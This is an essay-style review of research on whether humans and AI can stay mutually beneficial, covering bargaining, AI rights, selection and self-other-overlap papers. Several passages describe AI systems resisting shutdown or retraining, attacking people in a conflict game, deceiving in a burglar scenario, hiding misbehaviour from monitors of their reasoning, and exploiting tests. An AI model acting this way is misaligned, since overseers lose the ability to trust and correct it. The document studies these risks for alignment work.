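In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) tests Butler's guess with a bargaining model. A relationship between people and AI is mutualistic if each is better off than it would be without the other, which for people means better off than before AI. It is an exchange mutualism if both would still be better off even if the AI gave human welfare no weight, and otherwise a care mutualism. Care here means a pattern of behaviour, whether or not the AI has feelings.

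In the model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land and energy. The outcome depends on three quantities.

- **The share people need to match their earlier welfare.** Before AI they had everything. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, they need a quarter.
- **The share that keeps people contributing.** Below this level, the human labour and institutions that the AI relies on break down. The example here sets it at 10%.
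- **The AI's independence.** This is how productive the AI would be without any human contribution, as a fraction of its full productivity. At 0 it could produce nothing alone, and at 1 it would lose nothing.

Take an AI with an independence of 0.6 that cares only about its own output. If it keeps all the resources, it produces 60% of its maximum. If it gives people a quarter, they keep contributing and it works at full productivity with the other three quarters, so it produces 75%. It therefore gains by giving them the quarter. With an independence of 0.8 it would produce 80% alone, and would rather keep everything. Exchange can leave both sides better off only if

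independence < 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

The table applies Mohseni's formula for human welfare, in which each extra unit of resources adds less welfare than the one before. If people needed more than a quarter just to keep contributing, that larger share would replace 0.25 in the formula.

| AI's independence | Largest share it could give up without losing | Human welfare with that share (before AI = 100) |
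|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 137 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 111 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 100 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 87 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

The AI's raw capability does not affect the limit. An AI that becomes ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with and without human help, so the comparison between the two does not change. Capability matters if it also makes the AI more independent, and Mohseni assumes that it does without proving it. If new tasks for people keep appearing, the AI might always depend on human help.

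An AI that depends heavily on people can still leave them worse off than they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if it failed, and a conflict could leave them with less than they had before. Suppose a conflict would halve their earlier welfare, to 50 on the scale in the table. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power could then offer them just the 10% that keeps them contributing. They would accept, because their welfare would be 52 instead of 50. This could happen even if the AI's independence were zero.

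The AI must also need something that it can't get from competing suppliers. If several groups of people can provide the same input, they will undercut one another until each receives only what it would have without a deal. The few who control a scarce input, such as advanced chips, might do well while everyone else becomes poorer. In Jha's account, peace in the Indian ports similarly required a service that was hard to replace and a way to share the gains.

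Economists offer a more hopeful argument from comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do either research worth 100 or ten pages of bookkeeping, while a person can do one page. Each page would take the AI a tenth of an hour, in which it could do research worth 10. It would therefore gain by paying a person less than 10 for the page, even though it is ten times as fast. But the person also needs food, land and energy. If those resources could run another AI that does research worth 50, the first AI would gain more by using them for that. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who expects well-paid human work to survive but makes an exception for this case.

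Butler's comparison with horses is unfortunate because, as Mohseni notes, most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Much older partnerships can also end when one partner is replaced. Mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells, have lived inside their hosts for more than a billion years, but one single-celled organism lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a substitute for what the mitochondrion did.

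If an AI no longer needs people, it must care about them for the relationship to stay mutualistic, and the care may have to be strong. In the example, a fully independent AI gives up a quarter of its output to restore people to their old welfare, which is 0.63 in the model's units. It will do so only if

(weight on people) × 0.63 ≥ (weight on its own output) × 0.25 × capability

The two weights add up to 1. People need a weight of about 0.28 if capability is 1, 0.80 if it is 10 and 0.98 if it is 100. The exact figures depend on the units. The weight approaches 1 only if the AI can always use more resources. The weight would stop rising if human resources became more productive as fast as the AI did, because people would then need a smaller and smaller share.

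Incentives work on an AI with almost any goals, so people can use them without knowing how to build care into a machine. Mohseni concludes that incentives can give people time to solve that problem but can't replace a solution.

### Contracts with machines

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose laws that would strengthen the incentive. They consider AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals that partly conflict with human ones. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property, and the developer can switch it off or retrain it. A system that expects this has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to disable it.

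Salib and Goldstein model conflict between people and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can, rather than give them a right not to be switched off. They argue that every protection of that kind requires people to give something up, so an AI would doubt that people would honour it for long.

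Trade differs from protection because both sides gain. If a buyer values goods at 6 and pays 3 to a seller who values them at 1, the buyer gains 3 and the seller gains 2. Without enforceable contracts, each side would fear being cheated. If contracts were enforceable, people might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, and then trade again.

In the example, attacking a peaceful partner brings a one-time gain of 2,000. If peaceful trade were worth 100 a year to each side, it would take 20 years to match that gain. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, so the threat of a fine could deter it.

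With these numbers, trade doesn't remove the danger completely. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The prisoner's dilemma has become something like a stag hunt, in which both sides prefer to cooperate but each needs to trust the other to do so. Contracts would also let AI systems gain wealth that they could use to become more independent. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AI systems would gain power this way, but expect the rights to reduce the risk overall.

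Salib and Goldstein's proposal can't work for an AI that gains nothing from trading with people. Mohseni points out that they set aside systems so capable that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. Someone would have to enforce the law against such a system. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on whether that AI cares about them.

Matthew Barnett (2024) wrote in a forum post, also called *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that Salib and Goldstein's article matched many of his own thoughts. He is less worried than Mohseni about AIs becoming independent of people. Mohseni reports Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If people want only goods and services, a rich enough economy can supply these cheaply, and an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what people have.

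Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get all it wants without using anything people have. But if its goals have no limit, it will always have a use for more land and energy, and it could outbid people for both without attacking anyone. The number of horses in America also fell without anyone setting out to get rid of them. People may also want the power to correct an AI when it goes wrong, and an AI could find that much harder to grant than food and housing.

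### Which systems people keep

Even if AI systems need people, the helpful ones won't necessarily spread. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) explains why. Suppose one family of AI models spends resources on public health. A healthier population can build and maintain more AI systems, but rival families benefit just as much without spending anything. The helpful family will therefore grow more slowly unless people give it something its rivals don't get.

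In Lo and Zhao's model, people can restore AIs after a breakdown. Copies of an AI model share the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its responses) and often the same infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. If people mainly restore the copies that have helped them, a copy that helps people now is more likely to be restored later.

Suppose such a failure happens in 2% of cycles of training and deployment, and helping takes 10% of the resources a copy could otherwise use to multiply. If no copy helps, and people never restore unhelpful copies, the first failure destroys the whole family. If every copy helps, the family grows 10% more slowly in every cycle without a failure. If the family also can't repair itself, it grows fastest in the long run when the proportion of helpful behaviour equals the chance of failure divided by the share of resources that helping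 takes, or 0.02/0.10 = 20%.

Mistaken restoration and self-repair both lower this figure. The table gives results from Lo and Zhao's formula. An accuracy of 95% means people restore 95% of helpful copies and 5% of the others.

| Accuracy of human restoration | AI's capacity for self-repair, relative to human help | Proportion of helpful behaviour that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
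| 95% | None | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | None | 0% |
| 100% | 21% or more | 0% |

An AI that can repair itself a little can therefore still help people, but in this example it stops helping once its own capacity for repair reaches only about a fifth of what people provide.

Rewards given in ordinary times can have a much larger effect than help after a breakdown. With 95% accuracy, an extra reward worth about 11% of a copy's normal resources would make up for what it loses by helping, and selection would favour copies that always help. This is the most promising part of the model, because people still have considerable influence over which systems receive money, computing power and further training.

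It may not last, since several things could weaken the link between helping and reward:

- AI systems may invest in repairing themselves. In the model, once this gives more protection for its cost than helping people does, selection switches from one to the other abruptly.
- The number of AI copies may grow until the human help available to each is negligible.
- People may stop checking. Telling helpful systems from unhelpful ones takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits, so each person would rather leave the work to others.
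- AI systems may learn to fool the people who check. Lo and Zhao cite a test in which developers penalized models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it.

Stronger penalties don't solve the last problem if they make deception more worthwhile than real cooperation. In Mohseni's separate model of selection, weak penalties fail for a different reason. Suppose that caring systems leave people a quarter of the resources and selfish ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and confiscate 40% of what they have, selfish systems lose 20% on average. That is less than the 25% that caring systems give up, so selfish systems spread.

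Even if AIs remain somewhat helpful, they may not help enough to sustain the human population. In Lo and Zhao's model, unhelpful AI activity reduces human population growth, and more so as AI becomes more common. They ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, differing only in the timing of failures. In 52% of them, helpful behaviour rose within ten human generations to a level that let the human population keep growing. However, an AI population that can't repair itself at all never drives people to extinction in the model, because a shrinking human population can't restore the AIs after failures.

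Selection in this model acts on behaviour, whatever the motive, so a system that helps because people reward it spreads as well as one that cares. Early hunters may have been hard to fool because they watched each other at work, but people check AI systems through tests that the systems can sometimes recognize or exploit. Selection could therefore produce behaviour that looks like care but stops when the checking stops. It could also produce real concern, as it apparently did in humans, and neither model shows which is more likely.

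### What contact would change inside an AI

Working together for years may change people, but it usually doesn't change a language model, because the model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Helping a thousand users doesn't alter how it responds to the next one. Contact can still affect its behaviour in a few ways.

During a conversation or a long task, earlier events influence what the model does next, but only while it has a record of them. Chen's agents, for instance, divided points differently after reading a record of earlier rounds.

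Some assistants also keep notes between conversations. A note that Maria is patient and honest may lead a model to trust her, but it concerns only Maria and doesn't change the model itself. Deleting the note would end the trust, whereas a friend who lost his diary would still care about her.

Developers can make a deeper change by training the model further on records of past work. This alters the weights in every copy of the new version. An attitude learned from a few thousand users could then affect how the model treats millions of people it has never dealt with, whereas in humans the effects of contact are often weaker toward people they haven't met. This possibility is the main reason to take learning seriously as a way for an AI to come to care about humans.

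Working with people gives an AI model examples to learn from, but what it learns from them depends largely on what the developer chooses to reward. If training rewards answers that users rate highly, the model learns to earn high ratings, which it can do by flattering people or by caring about them.

In Hein's experiment, the Swiss men responded more to a stranger's pain after they learned to expect good treatment, but this relied on human brains that already had a capacity for empathy. An AI might learn just as accurately that people keep their promises and still not care whether they suffer. It might also learn that some people are cruel.

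### Overlap between self and other

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to train something like that missing step directly. They took their idea from brain research on empathy, which has found that unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their brain responses to their own pain and to other people's. They reasoned that an AI might deceive others less if it processed information about them more like information about itself.

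They tested this with a story about a burglar called Bob. The model is in a house with Bob, and both want to steal the same valuable object. Only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks, and the model can point him to the right room or to one with something cheap. The training had three steps:

1. The researchers gave the model pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one the model planned the theft and suggested a room to itself, and in the other Bob planned the theft and the model suggested a room to him.
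2. They measured how much the activity inside the model differed between the two.
3. They adjusted the model to reduce the difference.

The table shows how often three open models misled the other character in the original story and in a new one about a treasure hunt.

| Model | Burglar story, before | Burglar story, after | Treasure hunt, before | Treasure hunt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 74% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
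| Gemma (27 billion) | 100% | 9% | 100% | 0% |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100% | 3% | 100% | 0% |

Asking the models to be honest, instead of training them, had almost no effect. The trained models kept most of their general ability, and could still nearly always tell when Bob believed something different from what they knew. This last ability matters because an AI that confused people with itself could not work out what they needed.

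The results on the new story suggest that the two larger models learned more than a fixed answer to the original one. But the new story was a similar test, and the smallest model barely changed on it. All three models were small compared with the leading systems of 2026. The experiment also measured honesty, not care, and telling a burglar where the valuables are doesn't show concern for his welfare. Even with complete overlap, an AI would give other people's welfare only as much weight as its own, and nobody has shown that these models give their own welfare any weight.

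### Maternal care and shared values

According to Mohseni, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. This comparison fits the problem better than trade does, because a mother is far stronger than her baby and doesn't protect it in exchange for anything. If an AI had a motive like that, its independence would no longer be a threat.

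*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this choice of model. It traces human morality to the care that mammals give their young, which social evolution extended to mates, relatives and eventually whole societies. The rival account of human cooperation, which starts with infants seeking care, also puts this bond near the beginning.

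But the comparison describes a goal without explaining how to reach it. Mammals evolved to protect their young because offspring carry their parents' genes, whereas an AI that gives resources to people may leave fewer copies of itself. Maternal care can also be narrow, since a mother may put her own child ahead of many others. A good mother also often overrules her child, but the child eventually grows up. People who remained in an AI's care might never gain the right to overrule it, which would bring them close to the comfortable dependence that Butler warned about in *Erewhon*.

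Zeng and colleagues want people to take a more active part. Under their proposal, super co-alignment, people and AI would shape their values together. People would keep the final say, and automated tools would help find and correct bad values in AI systems. Developers would give AI a sense of self, an understanding of other minds, and empathy early on, much as adults teach a child. Human values would have to change too, for example to include respect for an AI's privacy and continued existence.

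The timing is the best part of the proposal. Mohseni and Lo and Zhao agree that people should act while they still have influence over AI. An AI that cared about people before it became independent might continue to care afterward, much as toddlers help strangers they don't depend on. Zeng and colleagues also cite early studies in which artificial agents with a form of empathy put others' interests ahead of their own.

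Their own article, though, is a plan and reports no experiments. They assume that a sense of self will lead to empathy, but it could equally lead an AI to protect itself. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an AI can use its understanding of other minds to deceive them. Shared control over values also raises Mohseni's problem of bargaining power, because a far more capable AI might persuade people to accept values that suit it and to believe they had chosen those values themselves. Zeng and colleagues admit that nothing would guarantee harmony and that both sides would have to succeed.
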